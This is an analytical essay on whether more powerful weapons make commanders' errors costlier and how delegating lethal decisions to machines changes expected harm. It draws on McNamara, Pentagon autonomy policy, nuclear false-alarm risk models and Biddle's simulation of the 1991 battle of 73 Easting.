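# Weapon power, commander error and the delegation of lethal decisions to machines

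## The claim, its premises and the terms it needs

Military commanders sometimes order attacks they should not, and sometimes hold fire when they should shoot. Strategists have long argued that stronger weapons make such mistakes more harmful. The argument now also bears on whether armies should let machines select and attack targets.

The best-known version of the claim comes from Robert McNamara, who was US Secretary of Defense for seven years under Presidents Kennedy and Johnson. At the start of Errol Morris's documentary *The Fog of War* (2003), he said that any honest commander will admit to having killed people unnecessarily, "his own troops or other troops", through errors of judgement. The dead may number a hundred, or perhaps a hundred thousand, "But, he hasn't destroyed nations." McNamara added that such a commander can learn, perhaps after making the same mistake three times, but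 hopefully not four or five. With nuclear weapons, he said, there is no learning period: "You make one mistake and you're going to destroy nations."

### The premises

Call it a commander error when a person with authority to decide wrongly uses force, or wrongly holds it back, whether from bad information, bad judgement or bad procedure. Weapon power is the harm a weapon can do in one use, through its yield, range, accuracy or rate of fire. In these terms McNamara's argument has four premises:

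1. Commanders err, and nothing brings the rate of error down to zero.
2. The harm of an error grows with weapon power.
3. Armies improve by surviving their mistakes.
4. Above some level of weapon power, an error leaves no chance to improve.

Hardly anyone disputes that commanders err, and the premise requires only that their error rate be above zero. Later in the film, McNamara told Morris that the "indefinite combination" of human fallibility and nuclear weapons will destroy nations. This conclusion depends on time. If the yearly chance of disaster is small but does not shrink, disaster becomes nearly certain over a long enough period, though it can remain unlikely in any given decade. The Harvard Gazette's *When the fog clears* (2004), a report on a talk he gave at Harvard, has the same sentence without "indefinite". That version is too strong, because fallible people have held nuclear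 weapons since 1945 and the nations still exist.

Harm may not always grow with a weapon's power, because accuracy is part of that power, and an accurate weapon may kill fewer bystanders than a crude one aimed at the same wrong target.

McNamara had evidence for the premise about learning from his own service in the Second World War. He was teaching at Harvard Business School when the Army Air Forces took him on to analyse bombing operations. One study found that 20 percent of the planes sent to bomb Germany turned back before they reached the target. Crews had to write down their reasons on a form, and the analysts concluded that these reasons were "baloney" and that the men had turned back because they were afraid. Their fear was reasonable, because the force was losing 4 percent of its planes per sortie and a tour lasted 25 sorties, so at a constant rate only about 36 crews in 100 would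 have finished one. Curtis LeMay, then a colonel commanding a bomber group, announced that he would fly in the lead plane on every mission and court-martial any crew that failed to go over the target, and the abort rate fell overnight.

The second episode concerns the B-29, a new long-range bomber. Crews flew it from India to an airfield in China, unloaded fuel there, and flew back for more until they had stockpiled enough to bomb Japan. Some planes had to refuel in China to get back to India. LeMay decided the scheme was worthless and persuaded his superiors to move the bombers to the Mariana Islands in the Pacific. In both episodes, an army survived a bad arrangement and then fixed it.

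Vietnam weakens the contrast McNamara drew between conventional and nuclear war. The Harvard Gazette recounted that McNamara wrote to President Johnson in 1967 recommending withdrawal. Johnson consulted a group of senior experts, who advised him to go on as before. The United States survived its mistakes in that war for years without correcting them. Nuclear weapons take away the time to learn from mistakes, but armies often fail to learn even when they have that time.

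The last premise does not follow from the others. An army can still hold an inquiry after a weapon kills ten times as many people, so the claim that learning stops at some level of weapon power needs its own evidence. The claim also needs careful wording, because people cannot learn from the catastrophe itself but evidently can learn from a near miss. McNamara took his lesson about nuclear weapons from the 1962 Cuban missile crisis, which ended without a war.

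### Two meanings of "costlier"

A commander's mistake can do more harm because the enemy's weapons inflict more damage in response, or because the commander's own weapons carry it out more thoroughly. Writers often fail to distinguish the two. The firebombing of Tokyo in March 1945 illustrates both.

High altitude had kept the B-29s safe from Japanese defences but made their bombing less accurate, as McNamara found in a report on their efficiency. LeMay brought the planes down to 5,000 feet and loaded them with firebombs. McNamara told Morris that at the debriefing a young captain, angry because he had lost his wingman, demanded to know who had sent a plane designed to bomb from 23,000 feet down to that height. If the lower altitude was a mistake, it harmed American crews by exposing them to Japanese guns. The raid's American bombs also burned 100,000 civilians to death, and if that was a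 mistake, the people it killed had no part in the decision.

Whether it was a mistake is a moral dispute as much as a military one. According to McNamara, LeMay argued that the alternative was to lose tens of thousands of American soldiers on the beaches. McNamara said that the two of them had behaved as war criminals. He also praised LeMay as the one senior air commander who cared solely about crew losses per unit of target destruction. By that measure, American deaths are losses and a burned city is the intended result. A commander who uses it will quickly learn from mistakes that the enemy punishes, but has no reason to notice mistakes that the enemy doesn't punish.

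The two kinds of harm from a commander's error need different remedies. Armour, dispersal and better tactics protect an army when the enemy exploits its errors, but they don't protect the people the army bombs by mistake, who depend on checks made before the weapon is fired. In a nuclear war, a mistaken order would cause both kinds of harm together, because it would destroy the other side's cities and the reply would destroy one's own.

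For decisions that people hand to machines, the useful quantity is harm per decision, which is the harm that follows if one human decision is wrong and a person or machine carries it out. It grows with weapon power and with the number of engagements (single attacks on single targets) that one decision sets off. A swarm of small drones released on one order can therefore have a higher harm per decision than a large bomb.

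### One argument, opposite conclusions

McNamara himself concluded that the weapons should be limited. He answered "Get rid of them!" when asked at Harvard what the Cuban crisis had taught him about nuclear arms.

Others can start from the same premises and conclude that the fallible person should be removed from the decision, if they add the premise that machines would err less. Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande come close to this position in *Defining Autonomy* (2026), written for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute. They want to move people back from the fighting, first to remote-control stations and eventually to a supervising role in which they no longer approve each attack. But their reasons have more to do with lives, money and speed than with error. When Iran shot down an American F-15E in April 2026, the rescue of its two-person crew took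 155 aircraft. They also use the premise about learning in a way McNamara did not have in mind, arguing that Russia learns from every engagement its autonomous systems fight and that the United States cannot keep up by deliberating.

A third group wants to keep machines out of lethal decisions. Early in 2026 the AI company Anthropic refused contract changes that would have removed safeguards against the use of its models in fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon retaliated with actions that *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) called unprecedented and coercive. Gallego (2026), a US senator, warned in a letter to the defense secretary that a foreign adversary could manipulate hastily fielded systems and deliberately set off an incident. The argument for keeping machines out also needs an added premise, either that machines err more often than people or that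 their errors spread further.

McNamara's premises cannot show which of these conclusions is right, because they concern error and power and apply to any machine that sometimes errs as much as to a general. Delegation, meaning handing authority over an engagement to a subordinate or a machine, changes how often the decider is wrong and how many attacks follow each error. How it changes them is a question of fact, and the answer may differ from one weapon to another.

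### Where errors enter an attack

The steps of an attack are finding a target, identifying it, approving the attack, firing, and assessing the result. Soldiers call this sequence the kill chain. In Ukraine, according to Bondar and Mande, hitting one target with one small piloted drone takes three to six people, including a pilot, an operator who watches the sensor feeds, an engineer who prepares the payload, and a commander who makes the decision.

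Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, describes a case that helps locate the errors. Aerial reconnaissance detects a formation of enemy tanks, and twenty minutes later a brigade launches a drone swarm at it.

At the finding step, the scouts may overlook the tanks or report inflatable decoys. Identification can fail in two ways. A false alarm means acting on a threat that is not there (the tanks are friendly, or are tractors), and a miss means failing to act on a real one. With the same sensors, a stricter standard of proof reduces false alarms but increases misses, so no standard eliminates both.

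Commander error in the strict sense occurs at the approval step. Its cause often lies earlier, since a brigade commander who trusts a wrong report will approve a wrong attack for sensible reasons. He may also have a perfect report and misjudge the danger to a nearby village. During the next step, firing, a software fault or a lost radio link can send the drones to something nobody approved, and the tanks may have moved since the scouts saw them. People tend to leave out the last step, assessment. A brigade that wrongly believes it missed may strike again, while one that wrongly believes it hit tanks records a success and repeats the method. All the learning in McNamara's argument depends on this step, and the bomber crews who wrote false reasons on their forms show how easily the people reporting can corrupt it.

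The US Department of Defense's rules on autonomy in weapons, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023, Directive 3000.09), cover only some of this. The directive lists causes of failure that include human error, coding faults, jamming, decoys and "unanticipated situations on the battlefield". It aims to reduce unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" and notes explicitly that this does not mean never engaging targets, so the department has in effect conceded that errors will not reach zero. However, it defines an unintended engagement as force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend as targets, or collateral damage beyond what the law and the commander's intent allow. If a commander misjudges the situation and picks the wrong building, and the weapon hits that building precisely, the engagement was intended on a plain reading. Many of the errors of judgement that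 McNamara described would therefore fall outside the definition.

### Autonomous, semi-autonomous, and software that only proposes

Under Directive 3000.09, a weapon is autonomous if, once switched on, it can pick its targets and attack them "without further intervention by an operator". It still counts as autonomous if a supervisor can step in and stop it. Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that the 2023 revision changed the 2012 version's "human operator" to "operator", but the new text defines an operator as a person, so the change makes little difference.

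A semi-autonomous weapon is intended to attack only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. Software may find, track and identify possible targets, alert the operator to them, rank the ones selected, time the shot and steer the weapon to its target. A fire-and-forget homing missile counts as semi-autonomous if the pilot's procedures make it likely that the seeker will find only the selected target when it switches on.

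The distinction between the two depends on one act, the selection of the target, and the wording leaves it unclear. Because one definition concerns what a weapon *can* do and the other what people *intend* it to do, a drone with two software settings can satisfy both. (The department treats such a weapon as autonomous when it decides which designs need senior approval.) The idea of a "specific target group" causes more trouble. A particular formation of enemy tanks qualifies, but a model of tank does not. Tan asks whether, if the formation in his example scatters for cover before the swarm arrives, the drones may hunt for single tanks that supposedly belonged to it. The directive is unclear on this, and if their attacks then violate the laws of war, it is uncertain whether the commander who approved the original target is responsible.

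A targeting support system is software that finds, ranks or proposes targets for a person to approve. The Maven Smart System, which the Pentagon made a formal program in March 2026, does this. Directive 3000.09 does not define targeting support systems, and it exempts systems that are not weapons.

On June 5, 2026, a presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive that contains these definitions. The deadline passed in early September, and as far as public reporting shows, the 2023 definitions still stand. The Congressional Research Service (2026) notes that states have not agreed on an international definition of lethal autonomous weapons.

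Part of the dispute comes from confusion about what the policy requires. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* (2026), a defense official maintained that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop". Yet CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, published before the 2023 revision, had explained that the directive neither bans autonomous weapons nor requires a "human in the loop", a phrase absent from Pentagon policy. The directive instead requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". In 2016, American diplomats described that standard as deliberately vague because the right level depends on the setting. Tan finds the rival standard, meaningful human control, just as ambiguous; broadly, it requires that people understand, limit and be able to stop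 a weapon's use of force. Even specialists such as Bondar and Mande are inconsistent, writing that nobody has fielded true end-to-end autonomy on a drone and, some pages later, that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems.

The more serious disagreement is over software. Bondar and Mande argue that the Pentagon still thinks of an autonomous weapon as a thing that flies, although the program that assigns targets to hundreds of drones may be what selects and engages those targets. They would extend the definition to any program that can select and engage targets without further human intervention, which would exclude a program that only proposes targets and waits for approval. The House Armed Services Committee went further in its defense bill for 2027, which would have the Pentagon revise the directive to cover mission planning. The lawmakers' concerns included target lists. An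 analyst quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* (2026) called this a "big change".

The present categories depend on whether a person or a machine selects the target, not on how much harm a wrong selection does. A drone that picks out a single vehicle by itself is therefore an autonomous weapon, while a program that gives an officer a list of a thousand names is outside the directive, even if he approves them all with one signature and the database behind them is wrong.

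## Calculating the expected harm of a wrong decision

Safety engineers usually define risk as expected cost: they multiply the harm of each possible outcome by its probability and add up the results. *Minimization of Attack Risk with Bayesian Detection Criteria* applies that definition to the detection of an attack. For decisions to use force, it gives:

expected harm = number of decisions × chance that each is wrong × harm if carried out × chance that nobody catches it in time

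Suppose a brigade approves 1,000 attacks in a month and 2 percent of them are wrong. Someone stops a quarter of the wrong attacks, and each of the rest kills three people. The expected toll is 1,000 × 0.02 × 0.75 × 3, or 45 deaths. Halving any of the four factors halves the toll, so better intelligence can save as many people as a smaller warhead.

Weapon power changes the harm a wrong decision causes, while delegation to a machine can change all four factors. A machine may make more decisions in a day than an officer could, and it may be wrong more or less often. It may also act too fast for anyone to stop it, or turn one human decision into many attacks. An analyst can count an order that releases 40 drones as one decision with the harm of 40 attacks, or as 40 decisions with the harm of one attack each, as long as the same method is used throughout.

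Delegating more of the decision to a weapon can raise the risk even when the explosive stays the same. Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, compared two weapons that destroy radars. The HARM, an American missile, flies for about four and a half minutes towards a radar its operator has in mind. The Harpy, an Israeli drone, searches a wide area for more than two and a half hours and dives into a radar it finds. If both had the same flaw and mistook civilian equipment for an enemy radar, the HARM would hit such equipment only if it lay within the seeker's narrow view during the short flight. The Harpy would have far longer to come across some, and its crew might be unable to recall the drone. A reusable drone with the same flaw and several missiles could keep attacking until it had fired them all. Scharre used "damage potential" to mean the damage a failing weapon can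 do before a person corrects it. He advised armies to add it up over every weapon of a type in use at once, since copies of the same software will have the same flaw.

The last factor depends on how the checks combine. An appendix to *Developing a Trusted Human-AI Network for Humanitarian Benefit* (2021) sets out the cases for a weapon whose operator and software can each veto an attack. Such a weapon hits a protected object, such as a hospital, only if both misjudge it. If each wrongly clears 5 percent of protected objects and their mistakes are unrelated, both will clear one in 400. If both rely on the same outdated list of hospitals, the figure can be as high as one in 20. The double veto also spares more lawful targets. If each wrongly spares 5 percent of them, again independently, the pair will spare nearly 10 percent.

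### When to fire

A commander sees signs of an attack and puts the probability that it is real at *p*. If he fires and there was no attack, the false alarm costs *F*. If he holds fire and the attack was real, the miss costs *M*. Both are extra costs, measured against what the right decision would have cost. Firing then has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *F*, and holding fire has an expected cost of *p* × *M*. He should fire when the first amount is smaller, which works out as:

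*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

If firing on a false alarm and missing a real attack are equally bad, the commander should fire when an attack is more likely than not. If a false alarm is nine times as bad as a miss, he should be 90 percent sure before firing, and if a miss is nine times as bad, 10 percent is enough. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) derives the general rule for software that sorts cases into two classes. In one of its examples, a bank is right to refuse a large card payment that is probably honest. By the same logic, it can be right to shoot at something that is probably harmless if a miss would be much worse than a false alarm.

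If the weapons on both sides become a hundred times as deadly, *F* and *M* both grow a hundredfold. The threshold depends only on their ratio, so it stays the same. Elkan compared such scaling to a change in the unit of account. McNamara's premise that power makes errors more harmful can therefore be true without commanders needing stronger proof before they fire. But they should be willing to spend more on getting proof, because a reconnaissance flight that prevents a given share of errors now prevents a hundred times as much harm for the same cost.

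In practice the two harms seldom increase together, because *F* depends mostly on one's own weapon and *M* mostly on the enemy's. Suppose a guard at a checkpoint sees a car that will not stop. A false alarm may kill a family if he has a rifle, or everyone in the street if he can only call in an air strike. The harm from letting a car bomb through is the same in both cases. If the two errors are equally bad with the rifle, and the air strike makes a false alarm ten times worse, the probability of a bomb needed to justify an attack rises from 50 to 91 percent.

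The result also depends on whose deaths the commander counts. LeMay's measure gives no weight to bystanders' deaths, so *F* shrinks towards zero and almost any suspicion justifies an attack. The algebra works equally well whether or not those deaths are counted, so it cannot be used to decide whose deaths should count.

Irreversible decisions need a further step, because a commander who holds fire can often still fire later but cannot undo having fired. Suppose a short wait would show whether the attack is real, and would cause harm *D* if it is. The commander should then fire at once only if *p* is above *F* / (*F* + *D*). With *F* and *M* both at 100 and *D* at 5, the threshold rises from 50 to 95 percent. If waiting would do as much harm as missing the attack altogether, *D* equals *M* and the original rule applies.

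The debate over launching nuclear missiles on warning is largely about *D*. The Carnegie Endowment (2019) explained that the United States developed the ability to respond during an attack, before it lost most of its nuclear forces, their command system and even the president. If waiting risks those losses, *D* is large. But Carnegie also says the time pressure creates two unacceptable risks: the president may fail to answer a real attack or may answer a false warning. War on the Rocks' *Launch Under Attack* contends that the United States would retaliate against a genuine attack in any case, so the option to launch early makes the use of nuclear weapons more likely only when the warning is false. If enough of the force and its command would survive, *D* is small compared with the harm of starting a nuclear war by mistake, and a president should wait until nearly certain that the attack is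 real.

A government can also make this choice in advance, as a policy. Paté-Cornell and Neu (1985) compared four policies, ranging from launching on warning to launching only after impact. For each, they proposed a way to calculate the probability of an accidental strike and the probability that a malfunction in the warning and command system would leave the country unable to respond. The same trade-off arises when an intelligence analyst decides whether to alert her superiors. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* (Blum and Paté-Cornell, 2018) models that decision using the attack on Pearl Harbor. The analyst in the model also has to consider how much lead time a response needs, since even a certain warning is useless if it comes too late.

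### How much an alarm proves

The firing rule depends on *p*, which people tend to overestimate when a good sensor sounds an alarm. Suppose an attack is under way in 1 of every 10,000 checks, and the sensor detects 99 percent of attacks and gives a false alarm in 0.1 percent of the checks when there is none. In a million checks there will be 100 attacks, and the sensor will detect 99. It will also give about 1,000 false alarms in the other 999,900 checks. So 99 of roughly 1,099 alarms, or about 9 percent, are real. If the alarm is the only evidence, firing makes sense only if failing to respond to a real attack would do at least ten times as much harm as firing on a false alarm.

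Detecting every attack would add only one real alarm per million checks, so the chance that an alarm is real would stay at about 9 percent. Cutting false alarms to a tenth would raise that chance to about 50 percent. With a second sensor of the same quality, an attack would be about 99 percent likely when both sound the alarm, provided their errors are unrelated. But if the same flock of birds or software fault can fool both, the second alarm adds little evidence.

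Beliefs formed before the alarm matter just as much. If political tension leads officers to think that an attack is under way in 1 of 100 checks, they will calculate a 91 percent chance of attack after an alarm from the same sensor. Their reasoning is sound if the tension has made an attack that much more likely. If they are merely frightened, they will treat weak evidence as strong.

*Out of the Loop Again* (2025) considers whether artificial intelligence could reduce both false alarms and misses in nuclear early warning. It might, but the scarcity of real-world data on nuclear war makes such a system hard to train and test. Engineers can count the false alarms, but the 99 percent detection rate in the example would have to come from simulations.

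### Errors that come together

Expected harm is an average, and two forces with similar averages can have very different worst days. In an example with invented rates, an army carries out 1,000 engagements a day. When people decide, each engagement has an independent 2 percent chance of being wrong. When machines decide, the chance is 0.5 percent on a normal day, but on one day in 100 a shared fault makes half the engagements wrong.

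| | People | Machines |
|---|---|---|
| Errors on a normal day | 20 | 5 |
| Errors on a day with the shared fault | – | 500 |
| Average errors per day | 20 | about 10 |
| Standard deviation (typical distance from the average) | about 4.4 | about 49 |
| Expected errors in 100 days | 2,000 | about 1,000 |

The machines make half as many errors on average, but in a year of daily fighting there would be a 97 percent chance of at least one day on which they made 500. People would make 40 errors in a day less than once in 10,000 days, and would practically never make 500.

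An army should choose the option with the lower average harm when the total harm is just the sum of the harm from each error. If each error kills two civilians whether it happens alone or alongside 499 others, and the army can repair the fault and continue, using the machines saves about 2,000 lives in 100 days. It would be hard to justify giving up those lives to avoid a single day with many deaths.

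The choice between people and machines should depend on the bad day when 500 errors together do much more harm than 500 errors spread over a month. They might destroy so many friendly units that the army loses the battle, or hit so many targets across a border that the neighbouring country goes to war. In this example, people make 2,000 errors over 100 days and the machines make 495 on their normal days, a difference of 1,505. People are therefore the better choice only if each of the 500 errors on the bad day does, on average, more than about three times as much harm as an ordinary error. A fault that wiped out an army or started a nuclear war would exceed that threshold.

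This comparison also assumes that someone knows how often bad days occur. If the fault struck on slightly more than 3 days in 100, the machines would no longer average fewer errors than the people. Yet a 30-day trial of the machines in the table would have a 74 percent chance of including no bad day, in which case its organisers would report 5 errors a day against the people's 20. Scharre drew on the theory of "normal accidents", according to which failures in complex, tightly linked systems are inevitable in the long run and their rate is hard to predict. The frequency of bad days may therefore be both the most important number in this choice and the one that testing is least likely to establish.

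Being able to stop the machines quickly would change the result more than further reducing their normal error rate. If the engagements are spread evenly over 24 hours and an officer notices the fault and halts the system after one hour, the bad day produces about 21 errors instead of 500. That is about as many as people make on an ordinary day, although the army also loses 23 hours of machine engagements.

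The standard deviation of 4.4 is the best case for people, because it assumes that they err independently. Scharre argued that thousands of people across a battlefield are extremely unlikely to make precisely the same mistake, which seems right for misread images and slips of attention. But soldiers share orders, training and intelligence reports, and a false report can mislead a whole division. They can also share a motive. In McNamara's wartime study, large numbers of bomber crews turned back out of fear.

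An army can't be sure that software from different companies will make independent errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the answers of 71 language models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on average, compared with 33 percent expected from random choice. The more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of three companies' models on 568 forecasting questions, though some of the answers may have leaked into the training data.

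*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) points out that two models will seem to agree too often if both fail on the hard questions, even if they are otherwise unconnected, and that the conclusion can change drastically with the baseline. Kim and colleagues partly avoided this problem by looking only at cases where both models were wrong. But their models were answering exam questions and rating job applicants, which are very different tasks from identifying tanks. Even so, the studies give a reason to test two suppliers' systems for shared errors before counting one as a check on the other.

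*Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) describes a 2021 theoretical result by Kleinberg and Raghavan, who showed that a scoring rule can look best to each decision-maker who adopts it and still leave society worse off than noisier, independent judgements would. Similarly, each brigade could be right that the new software outperforms its own officers, while the army as a whole takes on a risk that no brigade can see in its own results.

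### Small risks over many years

McNamara's warning about nuclear weapons depends on how a small yearly risk of catastrophe accumulates. If a country faces an independent 1 percent chance of catastrophe each year, its chance of avoiding one for 50 years is 0.99^50, or about 61 percent. The chance of at least one catastrophe is therefore about 39 percent over 50 years and 63 percent over a century.

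If people instead learned enough from near misses to cut a 1 percent yearly risk of catastrophe by a twentieth each year, the total chance of catastrophe would level off at about 18 percent.

In *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013) estimated the yearly risk that the United States or Russia would mistake a false alarm for an attack and launch missiles in response. They drew a fault tree, a diagram of the events that could combine to cause such a launch. They multiplied the probabilities of events that had to occur together and added the rates of alternative routes to a launch.

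The American warning procedure supplied the main steps. When one sensor system reports a possible launch, officers hold a "missile display conference". If a second system confirms the report, as when radar confirms a satellite warning, they hold a "threat assessment conference". If they then have high confidence in the warning, they call a "missile attack conference", which brings in the president. From 1977 to 1983, the United States held between 43 and 255 missile display conferences a year, and either zero or two threat assessment conferences a year. It is not known to have ever held a missile attack conference.

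The standard of evidence for a warning of attack drops in a crisis. According to a historical account that Barrett and colleagues quote, the American warning command gave equal weight to satellites, radars and strategic intelligence, and signs of attack from any two were enough for a high-confidence warning. Intelligence of high tension plus one faulty sensor could therefore have produced one. Barrett and colleagues accordingly assumed that a single unresolved alarm would reach the country's leaders during a crisis. They modeled the chance that a false alarm is still unresolved when time runs out as *e*^(−*w*/*y*), where *w* is the time available for a decision and *y* is the average time needed to explain a false alarm. With their most likely values for the United States, *y* is 3.5 minutes. If the missiles seem to come from Russian soil, leaders have about 20 minutes, and only 0.3 percent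 of false alarms stay unresolved that long. If the missiles seem to come from a nearby submarine, leaders have just over 3 minutes, and about 40 percent of false alarms are still unresolved by then.

Other inputs rest on very little evidence. Barrett and colleagues put the yearly chance of a US–Russian crisis between zero and 6 percent, with 2 percent, or one Cuban missile crisis in 50 years, as the most likely value. They assumed a crisis would last 13 to 30 days. They had no cases from which to estimate the chance that a leader who receives a false warning in a crisis will launch, so they treated every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely. For calm periods they had one case, a Norwegian research rocket that set off a Russian alert in 1995. They also included terrorist nuclear attacks that might look like an attack by the other country, but these turned out to matter much less than ordinary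 false alarms.

They then ran the model 10,000 times with values drawn from these ranges. If leaders might believe a false alarm even in calm times, the mean chance of inadvertent nuclear war was 2 percent per year and the median 0.9 percent. Ninety percent of the results lay between 0.02 and 7 percent. If leaders would believe an alarm only during a crisis, the mean fell to 1 percent and the median to 0.3 percent, with a range from 0.001 to 5 percent. About half the risk in the first case therefore came from crises, which on these inputs take up less than 0.2 percent of the time.

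A constant risk at the bottom of the broader range would give a 1 percent chance of war in 50 years, and one at the top would give 97 percent. We therefore cannot tell from the model whether the world has been safe or lucky. Much of the average comes from the assumption about launching in a crisis, which is in effect a coin toss used for lack of evidence. The historical record hardly narrows the range. Barrett and colleagues calculated that 37 years without such a war rule out, at 95 percent confidence, only a yearly risk above 8 percent. They noted that the researcher Martin Hellman had put the risk of nuclear war from all causes at around 1 percent a year. But they used his estimates of how often crises occur in their own model, so the agreement is weaker support than it looks.

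The estimates have errors in both directions. The false-alarm counts were already 30 years old in 2013, and Barrett and colleagues assumed that Russian systems behave like American ones. They thought their figures for crises and terrorism were probably too high, but also that the model left out many ways things could go wrong. They advised readers to give more weight to ranges and trends than to particular values.

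The comparisons between policies are more useful, because an error in the assumed chance of launching affects the results before and after a change in much the same way. If both countries credibly kept their missile submarines far from each other's coasts, the median yearly risk would fall from 0.9 to 0.3 percent in the broader case and from 0.3 to 0.03 percent in the crisis-only case. The risk would fall because leaders would have more time to find out that an alarm was false, while the power of each warhead and the number of false alarms would stay the same.

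## Whether deadlier weapons make battlefield mistakes costlier

Conventional war offers better evidence than nuclear crises do on how weapon power affects the harm caused by errors, because armies have fought thousands of battles and historians can count the losses. One of the most detailed arguments that errors do more harm when weapons are more powerful is based on the Gulf War of 1991, in which an American-led coalition drove the Iraqi army out of Kuwait.

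In the 1991 Gulf War, the coalition sent about 795,000 troops and lost 240, or fewer than one in 3,000. That was less than a tenth of Israel's loss rate in the Six-Day War of 1967. The most accurate published forecast of coalition losses was about three times too high, and most were more than ten times too high. In *Victory Misunderstood*, Stephen Biddle (1996) argued that neither American technology nor Iraqi incompetence explains the result alone. He argued that new weapons let a skilled attacker punish ordinary defensive mistakes far more severely than earlier attackers could, and that the coalition, with the same weapons, would have suffered heavy losses against defenders who made no such mistakes.

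His thesis concerns only one of the two senses of "costlier", the harm an enemy does to the side that makes the mistake. But it covers more than commander error, because most of the Iraqi mistakes were failures of preparation.

### Two Iraqi mistakes at 73 Easting

On February 26, 1991, the US 2nd Armored Cavalry Regiment was scouting ahead of heavier divisions in a sandstorm when it ran into a brigade of the Republican Guard, Iraq's elite force, near a map line called 73 Easting. Three American cavalry troops, each with 20 to 30 armoured vehicles, attacked at once. One troop, with 9 tanks and 12 lightly armoured Bradleys, hit 37 Iraqi tanks and 32 other armoured vehicles in about 40 minutes. By the end of the battle, the Iraqis had lost 113 armoured vehicles and about 600 men. Iraqi fire had destroyed one Bradley and killed one American.

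The Iraqis kept firing small arms as American tanks passed within a few hundred metres, and they counterattacked after dark. Biddle estimated that at least 600 Iraqi tanks resisted the main American advance, while the whole German army in Normandy had fewer than 500 tanks in July 1944.

One Iraqi mistake was that the Republican Guard piled loose sand around its vehicles on the surface, whereas Western crews dig their tanks into the ground and hide the soil. On a flat desert, the mounds revealed the vehicles from thousands of metres away and gave them no protection. American crews saw tank rounds pass through a mound and the vehicle behind it, then continue into the distance. Thermal sights, which form an image from heat, let American gunners see more than 1,600 metres farther than the Iraqis in the sandstorm. The gunners could not have seen or hit a tank behind enough solid earth.

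The other mistake was that the Iraqi commander did not treat silence from his observation posts as a warning. The Iraqis had put a few posts ahead of their main line, but the Americans apparently destroyed them before they sent any message. Armies can guard against this by agreeing beforehand that a missed check-in means the post has been attacked.

Air supremacy made this second mistake worse. During weeks of bombing, Iraqi crews had learned that aircraft aimed at vehicles and that their vehicles could not hit back, so they left few men on board and ran for the shelters when explosions began. This was sensible under bombing, but without warning of a ground attack it left them helpless against tanks. At 73 Easting many crews seem to have taken the first American tank fire for an air raid. A captured lieutenant said he learned of the attack when the turret of the next tank blew off. In one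 troop's sector, 18 minutes passed between first contact with the main Iraqi line and the first return fire the Americans observed.

Biddle thought such mistakes had been growing more damaging for most of the century. In March 1918, British mistakes let German infantry advance 40 miles, but the Allied front survived and the Germans lost an estimated 250,000 men. Tanks of the 1960s could exploit a mistake from 500 to 1,000 metres away, while American tanks in 1991 could do so from 3,000 metres with their first shot.

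### Refighting the battle by computer

Researchers from the US Army and two defence research bodies reconstructed 73 Easting minute by minute, using surveys of the battlefield and interviews with participants. Biddle used their data in Janus, an Army program that simulates individual vehicles, and changed the conditions of the battle. Under the historical conditions, the simulated American force lost two vehicles on average, close to the real figure.

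| American advantages | Iraqi mistakes | American vehicles lost |
|---|---|---|
| Thermal sights and air supremacy (historical case) | Poor positions, no warning | 2 |
| Thermal sights and air supremacy | None | Almost 50 |
| Thermal sights and air supremacy | No warning | 5 |
| Thermal sights and air supremacy | Poor positions | About 2 |
| Air supremacy only | Poor positions | 39 |
| Air supremacy only | Poor positions, no warning | 16 |
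| Neither | Poor positions, no warning | 40 |
| Both, but with a badly handled advance | Poor positions, no warning | More than 25 |

When the Americans had both advantages, the two Iraqi mistakes together saved them more than 45 vehicles. Without those advantages, they lost 40 of their 68 vehicles even though the Iraqis made both mistakes. None of the cases had this weaker attacker face a faultless defence, but it had only 28 more vehicles to lose, so the mistakes could have saved it no more than 28. In the simulation, the same mistakes therefore hurt the defenders more when the attacker had better weapons.

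The results of 39 and 40 are nearly equal because in both cases the Iraqi crews are in their vehicles when the attack comes. Either outposts have warned them or no aircraft have driven them out. They are in poor positions, but the American gunners cannot see them from far away.

Correcting only one mistake hardly helped the Iraqis against the full set of American weapons. With better positions alone they destroyed five vehicles, but with a proper warning alone they destroyed about two, the same as when they made both mistakes. Against Americans without thermal sights, a warning alone raised the number destroyed from 16 to 39. This matters for McNamara's premise that armies improve by surviving their mistakes, because an army that learns by trial and error has to notice that a change has helped. Against the most powerful attacker in the simulation, an army that fixed its outposts would have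 seen no benefit until it also dug in its tanks.

The attackers' mistakes also increase their own losses. In the last case, the American formation is strung out over about 30 kilometres, as a poorly trained unit might be after a long march. Small groups arrive one after another and kill many defenders from a distance, but enough Iraqis survive to shoot back when each group comes into view.

The pattern is more reliable than the individual numbers. Janus gives every crew American-level skill unless the analyst adds specific faults, so the defenders in the "faultless" case shoot, maintain their vehicles and coordinate their fire as well as Americans. The real Iraqis could not. Biddle acknowledged this and said the Republican Guard would have needed sweeping reforms to perform so well. Deeper holes and better sentries alone would not have let it destroy 50 vehicles.

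The high figure also depends on how the tanks dig in. Biddle assumed a sloping trench in which a tank waits completely hidden and drives up to fire only after its commander has seen a target. The Army ran its own version with the tanks' hulls below ground but their turrets always showing, and its results were much closer to Biddle's cases with one mistake left in. Biddle also kept the American vehicles on their historical routes in every case, though a real commander who was losing most of his force might have stopped.

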